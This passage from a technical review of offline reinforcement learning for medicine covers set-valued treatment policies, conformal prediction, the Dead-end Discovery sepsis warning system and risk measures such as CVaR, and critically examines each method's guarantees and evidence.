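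The proof is simplest when the benchmark treatment is fixed in advance. In practice, the benchmark is the treatment with the highest lower limit in the data, and that limit is more likely than most to be too high. With 25 treatments and independent errors, there is a 47% chance that at least one lower limit exceeds the treatment's true value. The researchers therefore suggest that it may be necessary to choose the benchmark using data from separate patients.

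The method also relies on the usual assumptions for learning from records. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment, and the records must contain everything that influenced the choice of treatment and the outcome. The intervals must also be valid, and the researchers concede that few methods can supply valid intervals for individual patients.

### Conformal prediction

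Conformal prediction builds sets without needing valid intervals. Suppose a program names skin diseases from photographs, and a clinic wants a list of diagnoses that includes the right one for at least 90% of patients. The clinic sets aside 99 photographs that the program was not trained on and for which a biopsy has settled the diagnosis. For each photograph, it computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the program assigns the true diagnosis a low probability. One such score is 1 minus that probability. The clinic sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. For a new patient, the list consists of every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

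If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the list contains the true diagnosis. This holds even for a poor program, but the lists are then longer, because a poor program gives high scores even to true diagnoses and so raises the threshold.

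The 90% is an average over all patients, which is called marginal coverage. If a tenth of a clinic's patients have rare conditions, the clinic could reach 90% by being right for 95% of patients with common conditions and only 45% of those with rare ones.

### Calibrating without knowing the best treatment

Computing the threshold requires past cases with known correct answers. A biopsy can provide the correct answer for a diagnosis, but no test can show which treatment would have been best for a past patient. The record contains one treatment and one outcome, and nobody knows how the same patient would have done on the alternatives.

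*Set-Valued Policy Learning* gets around this by using estimated answers. The researchers split the patients into three groups. On the first group they train an ordinary policy, and they treat its recommendations as if they were the best treatments. On the second they estimate the average outcome m(x,a) of each treatment, which gives the score

s(x,a) = max over a′ ≠ a of m(x,a′) − m(x,a),

the amount by which the best alternative beats treatment a. With survival estimates of 80 and 77, A scores −3 and B scores 3. On the third group they compute the scores of the recommended treatments and set the threshold as before.

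The 90% guarantee now applies to the policy's recommendation, which may be wrong. If the policy and the outcome estimates contain the same errors, the recommended treatments score better than the truly best ones would. The threshold is then too low and the sets are too small. To correct this, the researchers give each recommendation a probability r of being replaced by a random treatment. Random treatments tend to score worse, so the threshold rises and the sets grow.

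They proved that with enough randomness the sets contain a best treatment for at least 90% of patients, provided that random treatments tend to score worse than both the recommended and the truly best ones. The amount of randomness needed depends on the best treatments, which are unknown. Only r = 1 is certain to be enough, and then every answer in the third group is random. A set that contains a random treatment 90% of the time must contain 90% of all treatments on average, which would be 22 or 23 of the 25 doses in the sepsis task. The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for any r below 1 that is fixed in advance.

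Both methods were tested on simulated patients with four possible treatments. For about 64% of the patients, two treatments were tied for best, and the others had a single best treatment. Perfect sets would therefore have contained about 1.6 treatments on average.

| Method | Average set size | Sets with a best treatment | Exactly right, two best treatments | Exactly right, one best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
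| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 1.62 | 97% | 81% | 100% |
| Greatest lower bound, random forest | 2.64 | 100% | 31% | 18% |
| Conformal, strong policy, r = 0 | 1.49 | 97% | 70% | 99% |
| Conformal, strong policy, r = 0.1 | 1.63 | 98% | 84% | 97% |
| Conformal, weak policy, r = 0 | 3.45 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The two methods that never missed were the least useful. Lists averaging 3.45 of the four treatments give a doctor almost no guidance, and listing all four would have achieved 100% without any data. Narrow sets can leave out good treatments. With r = 0, the conformal sets from the strong policy omitted one of two equally good treatments for 28% of the patients who had two, wrongly implying that one was better. The linear model's good result also depended on the simulation, in which a straight line divided the two groups of patients. In a second simulation with a less regular pattern,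 its sets were exactly right for at most about a tenth of the patients with one best treatment. Nobody can fill in the last three columns of this table for real patients, so it is hard to tell whether a wide set is too cautious to be useful or a narrow one is overconfident.

### Scoring a set

How well patients would do under a set-valued policy depends on what the clinician picks from each set. Suppose a doctor receives the set of A, B and D from the earlier table, and the survival estimates are right. The expected result varies widely with the assumed choice:

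| Assumed choice | Expected survival |
|---|---|
| Always the worst treatment in the set | 60% |
| A random treatment from the set | 72.3% |
| Each treatment as often as clinicians gave it before | 78.2% |
| Always the best treatment in the set | 80% |

A set's worst-case score can depend entirely on one poorly studied treatment. Scoring the set as if clinicians chose from it at random is less severe. This score is still a lower bound on the real result if clinicians do at least as well as random choice, which seems a modest requirement.

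The third model uses the records to estimate how often clinicians gave each treatment to similar patients, and rescales these frequencies to the treatments in the set. This is realistic if clinicians keep prescribing as before, but the advice is meant to influence them. The model also scores uninformative sets too highly, because a policy that lists every treatment for every patient gets the average outcome that clinicians already achieved. In the simulation, where higher outcomes were better, the sets averaging 3.45 treatments scored 1.24 when choices were random and 1.50 when they followed past prescribing. The sets from the strong policy scored 2.28 either way.

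### Fertility treatment and trauma care

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* includes a fertility example about how much gonadotropin, a hormone that stimulates the ovaries, to give before in-vitro fertilisation. The data covered 18,538 treatment cycles with six dose levels, and the outcome was the number of follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature. The researchers built conformal sets with r at 0.6, 0.3 and 0. As r fell, the high doses dropped out of the sets first and the middle doses stayed. Most patients still had several acceptable doses.

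A doctor could use that freedom to avoid ovarian hyperstimulation, a dangerous overreaction to the hormone. The risk rises with the level of the hormone estradiol. According to the estimates, always giving the lowest dose in the set limited estradiol and reduced the follicle count by only a few. This is a good use of a set, but the sets have no guarantee at these values of r, and the follicle count is only an indirect measure of whether patients will have the baby they want.

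The trauma example used 32,480 accident records to study one decision, whether to give a massive blood transfusion, with survival as the outcome. With only two options, a set that contains both leaves the decision to the doctor. The researchers compared several versions of both methods, assuming that clinicians would choose as they had in the past. All versions scored about the same, close to the clinicians' own results. The researchers selected the greatest lower bound method with a linear model, which gave a single recommendation for 85% of 6,679 further patients and left the decision open for 15%.

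The records of these further patients contained no outcomes, so the researchers could not check the single recommendations against what happened. Confounding is also a serious worry, because doctors order massive transfusions for patients who seem to be bleeding to death. If they judge this partly by signs that nobody records, transfusion will look more harmful than it is. The confidence intervals do not allow for this bias, and more records would narrow them without removing it.

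### Treatments that serve different goals

More data would not settle a choice between fewer symptoms and less weight gain. In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) kept the two outcomes separate rather than weighing them in a single reward. They asked doctors only for the smallest difference on each scale that would make them change a treatment, all else equal. Their rule compares two treatments and recommends only one if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it returns both treatments.

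They applied the rule to CATIE, a large randomized trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, and treated a difference of 5 percentile points as meaningful for both symptoms and body mass index. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the alternatives on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass index. The rule returned both options for every one of these patients. That seems right, because the patient is the one who has to live with the symptoms or the weight.

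In the group whose first drug had not worked, clozapine was nearly 19 points better on symptoms, and the rule recommended it alone for most patients. For the slimmest quarter, the estimated harm to body mass index passed 5 points, so the rule recommended both options. This distinction is doubtful because the group had only 56 patients and the difference between slim and heavy patients was about as large as its standard error. The rule ignores confidence intervals, so noise can easily produce a set that is meant to express a conflict between goals.

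Laber and colleagues also simulated patients who weighed two outcomes differently. When 45% or more of the patients faced treatments with large effects in opposite directions, a single reward with slightly wrong weights could do almost as badly as a clinician who always picked the worst treatment in the set. A clinician assumed to pick the better treatment 75% of the time did fairly well whatever the patients preferred. When 80% of patients had one clearly best treatment, even a clinician who always picked the worst treatment in the set did better than one who chose correctly 75% of the time without the sets.

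Lizotte and Laber extended this work in 2016 by using a separate reward for each goal. *Near-Equivalent Q-Learning Policies for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Yazzourh and Moodie, 2026) describes their method as relying on Pareto dominance and taking patients' preferences into account. One treatment dominates another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Dropping only dominated treatments is hard to object to, but with more goals, fewer treatments are dominated and the sets become less informative.

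### Ranges of doses

A dose of insulin can take any value within a range, so a set of acceptable doses is one or more intervals. Many learning methods draw continuous doses from a bell curve around the best one, which leaves some chance of a dose that is far too high. *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions* (Li, Zhou and Zhu, 2023) replaces the bell curve with a distribution that is zero outside a region of near-best doses.

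They added a term to the Bellman equation that rewards a policy for spreading its choices over more doses. A parameter μ sets the weight of this term. On a graph of value against dose, the region contains the doses whose value is above a horizontal line, placed so that the area between the line and the curve is 2μ. If the value falls by c · d² at a distance d from the best dose, the region has the width

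(12μ/c)^(1/3).

A flat curve, where the exact dose matters little, gives a wide region. Dividing μ by eight halves the width. A doctor would have no natural way to choose μ, because it is neither an acceptable loss nor a level of confidence. Li and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the value with the best estimated return.

The method had the highest estimated return for nine of 12 people with type 1 diabetes, each with eight weeks of data. The learned doses were also simulated at the recorded moments after which blood glucose had left the range of 80 to 140 mg/dL. Glucose ended up in the range 82.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a risk-sensitive method and 44.6% for a standard method that uses a bell curve. The simulator and the policy came from the same records, so an error in those records could make the policy look good in the test.

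For one patient with a glucose level of 217 mg/dL, the acceptable insulin doses ranged from 3.15 to 6.19, almost a twofold difference. The method does not show how much of that range is due to a flat curve and how much to the choice of μ.

### Several decisions in a row

The guarantees in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* cover one decision and do not extend to a course of treatment, as Song and Marrero found with their yearly lists of blood-pressure treatments. Ertefaie and colleagues (2016) instead built sets of whole treatment plans that contain the best plan with a stated confidence. Comparing whole plans avoids the problem of accumulating losses but is practical only when there are few plans, and the sepsis task has roughly 10²⁵ possible plans.

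In an analysis of two treatment decisions in CATIE, Laber and colleagues kept a first treatment if at least one permitted rule for the second decision would make it a recommended choice. They found 61,659 such rules. This approach preserves as much choice as possible but, unlike a worst-case guarantee, does not protect against a bad second choice.

Yazzourh and Moodie adapted the margin to patient records with several decisions. They keep a treatment if

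Q(s,a) ≥ Q_max − ε · |Q_max|,

where Q_max is the highest estimated value in that state and ε is the margin. The absolute value keeps the best treatment in the set even when its value is negative, as it can be for the sickest sepsis patients, but the tolerated loss still depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

They apply the margin only once, near the end of treatment, and carry each retained value back through the earlier decisions as a separate plan. Applying it at every decision would make the number of plans grow exponentially. In a simulation of six months of chemotherapy, with 500 patients for training and 5,000 for testing, the resulting plans were almost indistinguishable from the best one, even with a margin of 90%. They suggest this is because many plans are about equally good in this simplified simulation. Another possible reason is that applying the margin at only one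 decision leaves little room for the plans to differ.

In their simulation of a single decision, most of the patients for whom the learned rule chose the wrong treatment had two treatments of similar estimated value, so a set with a modest margin would have included both. They suggest setting the margin to the typical size of the estimation error, but they do not yet have a way to attach a confidence level to their sets. The obvious candidate is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled patients, but it can fail when two treatments are nearly tied because a tiny change in the estimates then switches the recommendation.

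## Flagging treatments that lead to a dead-end

Records can show that a treatment is dangerous without showing which treatment is best. If nearly every patient who received a certain dose in a certain condition died, doctors have a reason to avoid that dose, even when the data are too sparse to rank the other 24. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, used this idea to build a warning system called Dead-end Discovery, which they tested on the sepsis task. It flags a treatment, or the patient's condition as a whole, that looks likely to end in death, but it doesn't recommend treatments.

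### Dead-ends and rescue states

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may live for hours or days after entering one, and doctors go on choosing treatments, but every later state is either another dead-end or death. In MIT News' *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Taylor Killian, one of the researchers, compared this to driving down a dead-end road, where every foot of the road is part of the dead end, starting from the turn into it.

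A rescue state is one from which the patient is certain to recover if given the right treatment at every step. A wrong treatment can still take the patient out of a rescue state, whereas no treatment can take a patient out of a dead-end. Most patients are in neither kind of state, because even with the best care they could either recover or die.

### From exploring games to reading records

The idea comes from work on learning by trial and error. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) covers tasks in which a program can make a fatal mistake and then carry on for a long time before the episode ends. A patent application for the method, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), describes a game in which the player has to cross a bridge. Many moves lead off the edge, the fall lasts a random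 time, and nothing marks the mistake when it happens. The program learns little during the fall. The application uses the term "bridge effect" for cases where a program that moves at random is more likely to enter a dead-end than to reach a reward, over any number of steps greater than one.

Their remedy was to cap how often the program may choose each action, with lower caps for actions more likely to lead to a dead-end. All estimated risks start at zero, so the program can try anything at first, and the caps tighten as it runs into dead-ends. The 2019 paper tested this on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other tasks.

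Patient records contain no new outcomes to correct the estimates, so the estimated value of a treatment that nobody tried remains either its starting value or a guess based on other patients.

### Two rewards that measure the risk of death

Patient records don't record when a dead-end began, so Fatemi and colleagues solve two artificial learning problems on the same records. The first gives a reward of −1 when the patient dies, the second gives +1 when the patient recovers, and all other rewards are 0. Both use a discount factor of 1, so a late death counts as much as an early one. The best achievable values in the two problems are Q_D⋆ and Q_R⋆, respectively.

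In the first problem, a stay that ends in death earns −1 in total, and a stay that ends in recovery earns 0. The expected total reward is therefore the probability of death with a minus sign in front. The policy with the highest expected reward is the one that makes death least likely, so

−Q_D⋆(s,a) = the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s.

The value of a state, V_D⋆(s), is −1 exactly when death is certain under every policy, which is the definition of a dead-end.

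With discounting, the value could no longer be read as a probability of death. At the usual γ of 0.99, a certain death 17 steps later would have a value of −0.99¹⁷, or −0.84, so a patient who was certain to die would seem to have a 16% chance of survival. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), which is not about medicine, keeps the discount and assumes that failure comes at most H steps after a dead-end begins. The discounted risk is then at least γ^(H−1) at a dead-end and 0 at a safe state, so a threshold can separate the two. This works for a robot that can always avoid failure. In medicine, patients can die even with the best care, so their risk can fall anywhere between those two values.

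The Bellman equation splits the risk into three parts. After treatment a, the patient may die before the next decision, with probability F_D. This contributes −1 through the reward. The patient may enter a dead-end, with probability P_D, which contributes −1 through the value of that state. Recovery contributes 0. Any other next state contributes its own lowest achievable risk of death, again with a minus sign, and M_D is the sum of these risks, each weighted by how likely the state is. Together,

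−Q_D⋆(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a).

By the same reasoning, Q_R⋆(s,a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, this equals 1 + Q_D⋆(s,a), so in theory the second problem adds no information. In practice, it gives a second estimate of the same probability, which Fatemi and colleagues use to confirm the first.

### The security rule

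Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it chooses dangerous treatments rarely enough. If a treatment leads to immediate death or a dead-end with a probability of at least λ, the policy may choose it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading there may be chosen at most 20% of the time. Nobody knows F_D and P_D for real patients, so the researchers replaced this condition with one that needs only Q_D⋆:

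π(s,a) ≤ 1 + Q_D⋆(s,a)

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s, and no longer a set of treatments.

M_D cannot be negative, so −Q_D⋆ is at least F_D + P_D. If F_D + P_D is at least λ, then −Q_D⋆ is also at least λ, and 1 + Q_D⋆ is at most 1 − λ. A policy that stays under the cap therefore meets the original condition for every λ.

A hypothetical patient has three possible treatments. If the patient avoids both death and a dead-end at this step, the best later care still leaves a 10% risk of death.

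| | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies before the next decision (F_D) | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Enters a dead-end (P_D) | 0% | 18% | 70% |
| Can still be saved | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Dies later despite the best care (M_D) | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Lowest achievable risk of death (−Q_D⋆) | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| Cap on choosing the treatment (1 + Q_D⋆) | 90% | 72% | 18% |

The original condition would allow A every time, B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. The caps are lower because they also count deaths that no later treatment could have prevented.

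### What the caps permit and forbid

The paper proves that the caps are sufficient for security as defined. It does not work out how well patients would do under them, but the table is enough to show that they could do badly. A policy that chooses C 18% of the time, B 72% and A 10% obeys every cap. Even with the best care afterwards, the risk of death is

0.18 × 82% + 0.72 × 28% + 0.10 × 10% = 35.9%,

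compared with 10% if the patient always receives A.

The reason is that each cap depends only on the treatment's own risk, not on the alternatives. Suppose one treatment is harmless and another kills 20% of patients. The rule lets a policy choose the deadly one 80% of the time, which would kill 16% of patients for no benefit. Over a long course of treatment, the caps offer almost no protection. For the patient with 18 decisions, each between a safe treatment and one that kills 5%, the cap on the risky treatment is 95%. A policy that gives the risky treatment as often as the cap allows leaves a 42% chance of survival, compared with 40% if there were no cap and the policy always gave it.

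The caps can also rule out the best policy. Treatment A is the safest of the three, but its cap is 90%, so B or C must make up at least a tenth of the choices. That raises the lowest possible risk of death from 10% to 11.8%. The same thing happens whenever even the best treatment carries some risk. This matters little for a program that is exploring, since it has to try different actions anyway, but nobody would want a hospital to give one patient in ten the second-best treatment just to satisfy a cap.

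For some patients, no policy can obey the rule. The probabilities of choosing the treatments must add up to 1, so the caps must add up to at least 1. If three treatments carry risks of 60%, 80% and 90%, the caps are 40%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 70%. Giving no treatment doesn't avoid the problem, because in the sepsis task that is one of the 25 actions and has its own cap. At a dead-end every cap is 0, but the impossible rule does no harm there because no treatment can change the outcome. In the example with three treatments, though, the least risky one would save four patients in ten. The theorem is still true because it applies only to policies that obey the caps and doesn't guarantee that one exists.

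With 25 treatments, the caps become impossible to meet once the average risk exceeds 96%, so this should only affect patients close to a dead-end. For all other patients, the problem is that the caps are weak. In the sepsis study, the researchers flagged treatments by comparing their estimated values with fixed thresholds, so the study tests the risk estimates but not the caps.

### LifeGate

Fatemi and colleagues first tested the estimates on LifeGate, a grid with known dead-ends. A program can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and has to reach a "life gate" while avoiding the "death gates". In the ordinary part of the grid, a drift pushes the program to the right 40% of the time, whatever move it chose. Another region consists entirely of dead-ends, where the program moves right with a probability of 70% at each step and otherwise stays where it is, until it reaches a death gate.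 The program receives only its coordinates, which don't directly indicate that its moves no longer have any effect.

The team trained the program with Q-learning and stopped before the values had fully converged. Thresholds of −0.7 for V_D and 0.7 for V_R separated most dead-ends from the other squares. On the recovery values, a corner outside the region was wrongly flagged as a dead-end, and some squares in the region's top row were missed. A threshold of −0.2 on V_D would give an earlier warning, while the program could still turn back.

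LifeGate shows that the theory works when the program can explore freely and gather as much experience as it needs. The researchers could also compare the flags with a map of the true dead-ends, but nobody has such a map for sepsis.

### From patient records to flags

For the sepsis task, the researchers trained three neural networks. The first, the state network, replaces the 750 clusters of the original study. At each 4-hour step, it takes in 44 measurements and the previous treatment and condenses the patient's history into 64 numbers. The researchers trained it to predict the next set of measurements because they expected that numbers good enough for this would also describe the patient's condition well.

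The D-network and the R-network take these 64 numbers and estimate Q_D⋆ and Q_R⋆ for all 25 treatments. Both use double deep Q-learning, in which one copy of a network picks the best next action and another copy estimates its value. This reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it.

A red flag requires a D-value below −0.25 and an R-value below 0.75. A yellow flag has looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. The system judges a treatment by its own values and the patient's condition by the median values over all 25 treatments. In theory, a state's value is that of its best treatment, but the researchers preferred the median because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is the most likely to be too high by chance.

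A patient's condition can therefore be flagged red without being a true dead-end. At a true dead-end, all 25 treatments have a D-value of −1, but a condition can turn red when 13 of them have an estimated risk of death above 25%, even if the other 12 look safe. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as mathematical dead-ends.

Even the 25% is not a literal probability. Deaths are rare in the records, so the researchers built each training batch from 62 steps drawn at random from all patients and two final steps of patients who died. If patients had about 14 decisions each, as in the original sepsis study, an ordinary batch would contain a fatal step less than half the time, and the two added steps would give deaths nearly six times their natural weight. A treatment immediately followed by death in 5% of patients would then appear to be followed by death in more than 20%. Overestimation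 pushes the values the other way, and no one knows which effect is larger for a given patient.

The researchers set the thresholds by looking at histograms of the values, and the histograms they show come from the test patients. They then counted flags in the same patients, so the reported error rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be in new patients.

### Flags before death

The study covered 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died within 48 hours of their last recorded observation. The researchers kept 2,942 patients (about 15%) for testing, of whom 282 died. The table gives the share of red flags at various times before the last record, among patients whose stay was long enough.

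| Hours before the end | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | Condition flagged, patients who died | Condition flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

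The flags identify some patients who are going to die and rarely appear for survivors, but they miss most deaths. Four hours before death, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their condition.

Requiring both networks to agree made the flags more reliable. At 24 hours, the D-network alone flagged 16.3% of the treatments given to patients who died and 1.1% of those given to survivors. Adding the R-network removed about a quarter of the flags for patients who died and nearly half of those for survivors. Some errors remain because both networks learned from the same patients and use the same 64 numbers.

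The share of flags that are correct depends on how common death is. If the rates for treatments at 24 hours applied to all 282 patients who died and all 2,660 survivors, there would be about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for survivors, so roughly two in three flags would be correct. The rates for the patient's condition at 48 hours would give about eight flags for patients who died and five for survivors, so about three in five would be correct. The actual number of flagged patients who died was probably smaller than eight, because all the percentages reported for 48 hours fit a group of 185 patients who died, and 2.7% of that group is five people.

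The system would check each patient at every step, so it would have many chances to flag a survivor by mistake. Waiting to see whether a flag persists would reduce these mistakes. About 32.6% of the patients who died stayed red for roughly eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors, and by the same rough count nearly nine in ten of these lasting flags would be correct. But eight hours is a long time to wait when a patient is in septic shock.

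### Whether the flagged treatments did harm

A flag counts as "right" here if the patient died, whether or not the treatment contributed to the death. Fatemi and colleagues' claim that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival is therefore stronger than the table supports. At a dead-end, every treatment deserves a flag, even though none of them reduces the chance of survival. At 24 hours, 12.2% of treatments and 10.6% of conditions were red, so most of the flagged treatments may have gone to patients for whom most alternatives looked just as bad.

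Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* notes that sepsis kills more than 200,000 people a year in American hospitals and suggests that tens of thousands more might survive. Twelve percent of 200,000 is 24,000, but saving that many would require every flagged treatment to have caused a death that another treatment would have prevented. Patients in dead-ends cannot count towards the total, since by definition nothing could have saved them. The article also says that further testing is needed before any clinical use and that nobody has yet studied how the flags affect care or outcomes.

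Judging whether a treatment did harm requires comparing it with the alternatives available at the time. The researchers tried to do this for 151 test patients (77 of whom survived) who had at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. On average, the treatments doctors gave scored well below the fifth-best of the 25 options. Using the fifth-best as the comparison was sensible, because the highest scores are the most likely to be too high by chance. But some treatments may still score well only because doctors rarely gave them to patients in this condition.

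Survivors and nonsurvivors had similar estimated values and organ-failure scores before the flag, and then diverged. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that the two groups did not differ from the start, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Patients are flagged when their estimated values cross a threshold, so aligning them by their first flag guarantees that those values are similar at that point. The groups could still have differed in ways that the 44 measurements do not capture.

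The flag may also give doctors less advance warning than claimed. Killian told MIT News that the model was "almost eight hours ahead" of doctors in recognizing a patient's deterioration. But in the study's graphs, the estimated values begin to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and doctors sharply increased fluid and vasopressors when that fall began. This suggests that doctors had noticed something and acted before the flag.

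### The sickest patients receive the strongest treatments

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the increase in treatment may have helped push some patients into dead-ends, since the values fell before the flag appeared. This is possible because too much fluid can damage the organs of a patient with sepsis. But doctors also give more fluid and vasopressors because a patient is getting worse. A pattern of heavy treatment followed by death would be consistent with both explanations.

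The state network is supposed to separate a treatment's effect from the severity of the illness by comparing patients who were equally ill. But if doctors act on signs that nobody records, a treatment can look more harmful than it is, as with massive transfusions. A warning against high doses could then lead doctors to withhold them from the patients who need them most.

Rewards based only on death make this harder. *medR* points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care, so a program can learn "superstitious" lessons from the outcomes. *medR* trained its policies on a reward for stabilizing the patient, then used survival to evaluate that reward. In its tests, a mortality-only reward gave the lowest return for both sepsis and ventilation. These tests concerned policies that recommend treatments, but Dead-end Discovery learns from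 the same kind of mortality-based reward.

The researchers named the causal entanglement of treatments and outcomes as a subject for future work.

### How much evidence a warning needs

Dead-end Discovery is motivated by the claim that avoiding bad treatments requires less data than finding the best one. This is plausible for a treatment that kills patients within hours, but much less clear for a dead-end, because showing that a patient would have died whatever treatment followed requires evidence about treatments the patient never received. Q_D⋆ is the risk of death under the best later care, so estimating it requires optimizing over later treatments using the same limited records.

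Suppose that 100 patients in a certain condition all received a high dose of vasopressor and all died. Whether they were in a dead-end depends on how they would have done on the other 24 treatments. If the program keeps a separate value for each treatment and starts them all at −1, the untried treatments count as fatal and the program classifies the condition as a dead-end. If it starts them at 0 with the same records, the untried treatments count as harmless, the maximum in the Bellman equation selects one of them, and the condition appears to carry no risk. A neural network's values for the untried treatments are guesses based on patients that it represents as similar.

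Fatemi and colleagues proved that the caps still guarantee security with imperfect estimates if every dead-end has a value of exactly −1, no estimate is above 0, and no estimate is higher than one step of the Bellman equation would justify. Only the dead-ends need exact values, and these don't depend on any other states, because a dead-end leads only to death or to further dead-ends. They therefore call learning what to avoid an "exponentially smaller problem" than learning the best policy, at least when the program uses a table of values that all start at −1.

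On this basis, Microsoft claims that the method provably needs exponentially less data. That claim is too strong for the sepsis study, which used neural networks. The researchers concede that overestimation, a known weakness of such networks, breaks the third condition. Starting a table of values at −1 avoids optimistic estimates because anything unfamiliar is rated as deadly, but they concede that this may raise many false alarms.

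Overestimation hides dangerous treatments by moving the D-value up towards 0, which makes death look less likely, and the R-value up towards 1, which makes recovery look more likely. A treatment is red-flagged only if both networks agree, so an optimistic error in either one is enough to prevent the flag. The proof still holds when a dead-end's estimated value has not quite reached −1, but the guarantee weakens as the estimate gets further from −1. If the estimate is only −0.25, the red threshold, a policy could choose a certainly fatal treatment up to 75% of the time.

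The researchers reply that overestimation at least reduces false alarms, that users can adjust the thresholds, and that newer offline methods could replace the one they used. The last suggestion is the most promising, because a pessimistic method would directly counteract the overestimation. But it would also flag some treatments merely because few patients had received them, so doctors would need to know whether a treatment was flagged for that reason or because patients had died on it.

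### Deaths after doctors withdraw treatment

In the study, "death" means the last recorded point in the stay of a patient who did not survive, which may come hours or days before the patient died. The term also covers cases in which doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. A program cannot tell from these records whether a patient died because nothing could have helped or because everyone agreed to stop treatment.

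Fatemi and colleagues examined the notes of three patients who died, and all three sets mention a move to comfort care. For one of them, the estimated values dropped sharply around the time the patient went onto a ventilator and blood pressure fell. A nurse wrote that the patient's brother would visit that night and might agree to comfort care only. According to later notes, relatives wanted to withdraw life support and then remained undecided. The researchers read the notes as confirming that dead-ends exist. The notes do show that the values fell when the staff were losing hope, but the patient's death cannot establish whether the staff were right if their loss of hope influenced the care.

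If hospitals used the flags, this problem could get worse over time. A red flag might persuade a family to stop treatment sooner, the patient would die, and the death would count as evidence that the flag was correct when the program was retrained. The researchers insist that nobody should deny a patient treatment based on the system alone, and they intend a red flag as a call for immediate attention. On a ward, it would be hard to keep these two uses separate, because a warning that a patient is probably beyond saving could lead staff either to step in or to withhold treatment.

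### Later versions

The original study used data from patients at one Boston hospital. The researchers acknowledged that they did not test the system on another hospital's data, ask clinicians to review the warnings, or check how the results varied with patients' demographics.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared Dead-end Discovery with a version that estimates the whole range of possible outcomes. It used data from MIMIC-IV, and about 13.5% of the patients in the study died. It tried 100 threshold settings, rather than one pair, to measure how many deaths each version flagged at each false-alarm rate. It also tested a variant of the original method with a pessimistic penalty, the kind of replacement Fatemi and colleagues had suggested. But MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital, so this is not an external test.

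*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies the idea to anti-infective drugs that can damage the kidneys. Its system estimates the risks of eight outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and warns against drugs whose risks are too high. Separate risks are more useful to a doctor than a single flag, since a patient may accept a higher risk of dialysis for a better chance of survival. The system achieved an AUROC of 0.852 for death in intensive care and 0.923 for dialysis. AUROC is the probability that a patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are good, but predicting accurately who will need dialysis does not establish whether a different drug would have prevented it.

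*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) instead uses probabilistic model checking to assess the risk of death. This method calculates the probability of an outcome from an explicit model of how patients move between states. Within such a model, one can identify every dead-end exactly, as in LifeGate. But the transition probabilities still have to be estimated from data, and for a treatment that doctors almost never gave, the data provide no more evidence than they did for the D-network.

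## Giving weight to the worst outcomes and to individual harm

The dead-end warnings and the sets of near-equivalent treatments both rely on expected outcomes, in which good results for most patients can offset terrible results for a few. One remedy is to judge a treatment by its worst outcomes alone. Other methods limit the average harm a policy may cause, or count the patients who would have done better on a different treatment.

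### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose a hospital compares two treatments by how many of the next 90 days a patient spends at home. Each treatment has ten equally likely results:

| | Days at home | Mean | VaR at 20% | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0, 10, 60, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 80, 80 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Treatment B | 30, 40, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70 | 55 | 40 | 35 |

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the outcome that marks off the worst fraction α of cases. At 20%, it is the second-worst of the ten results. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within that worst fraction, here the average of the two worst results. For an outcome Z,

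CVaR_α(Z) = VaR_α(Z) + (1/α) · E[ min(Z − VaR_α(Z), 0) ].

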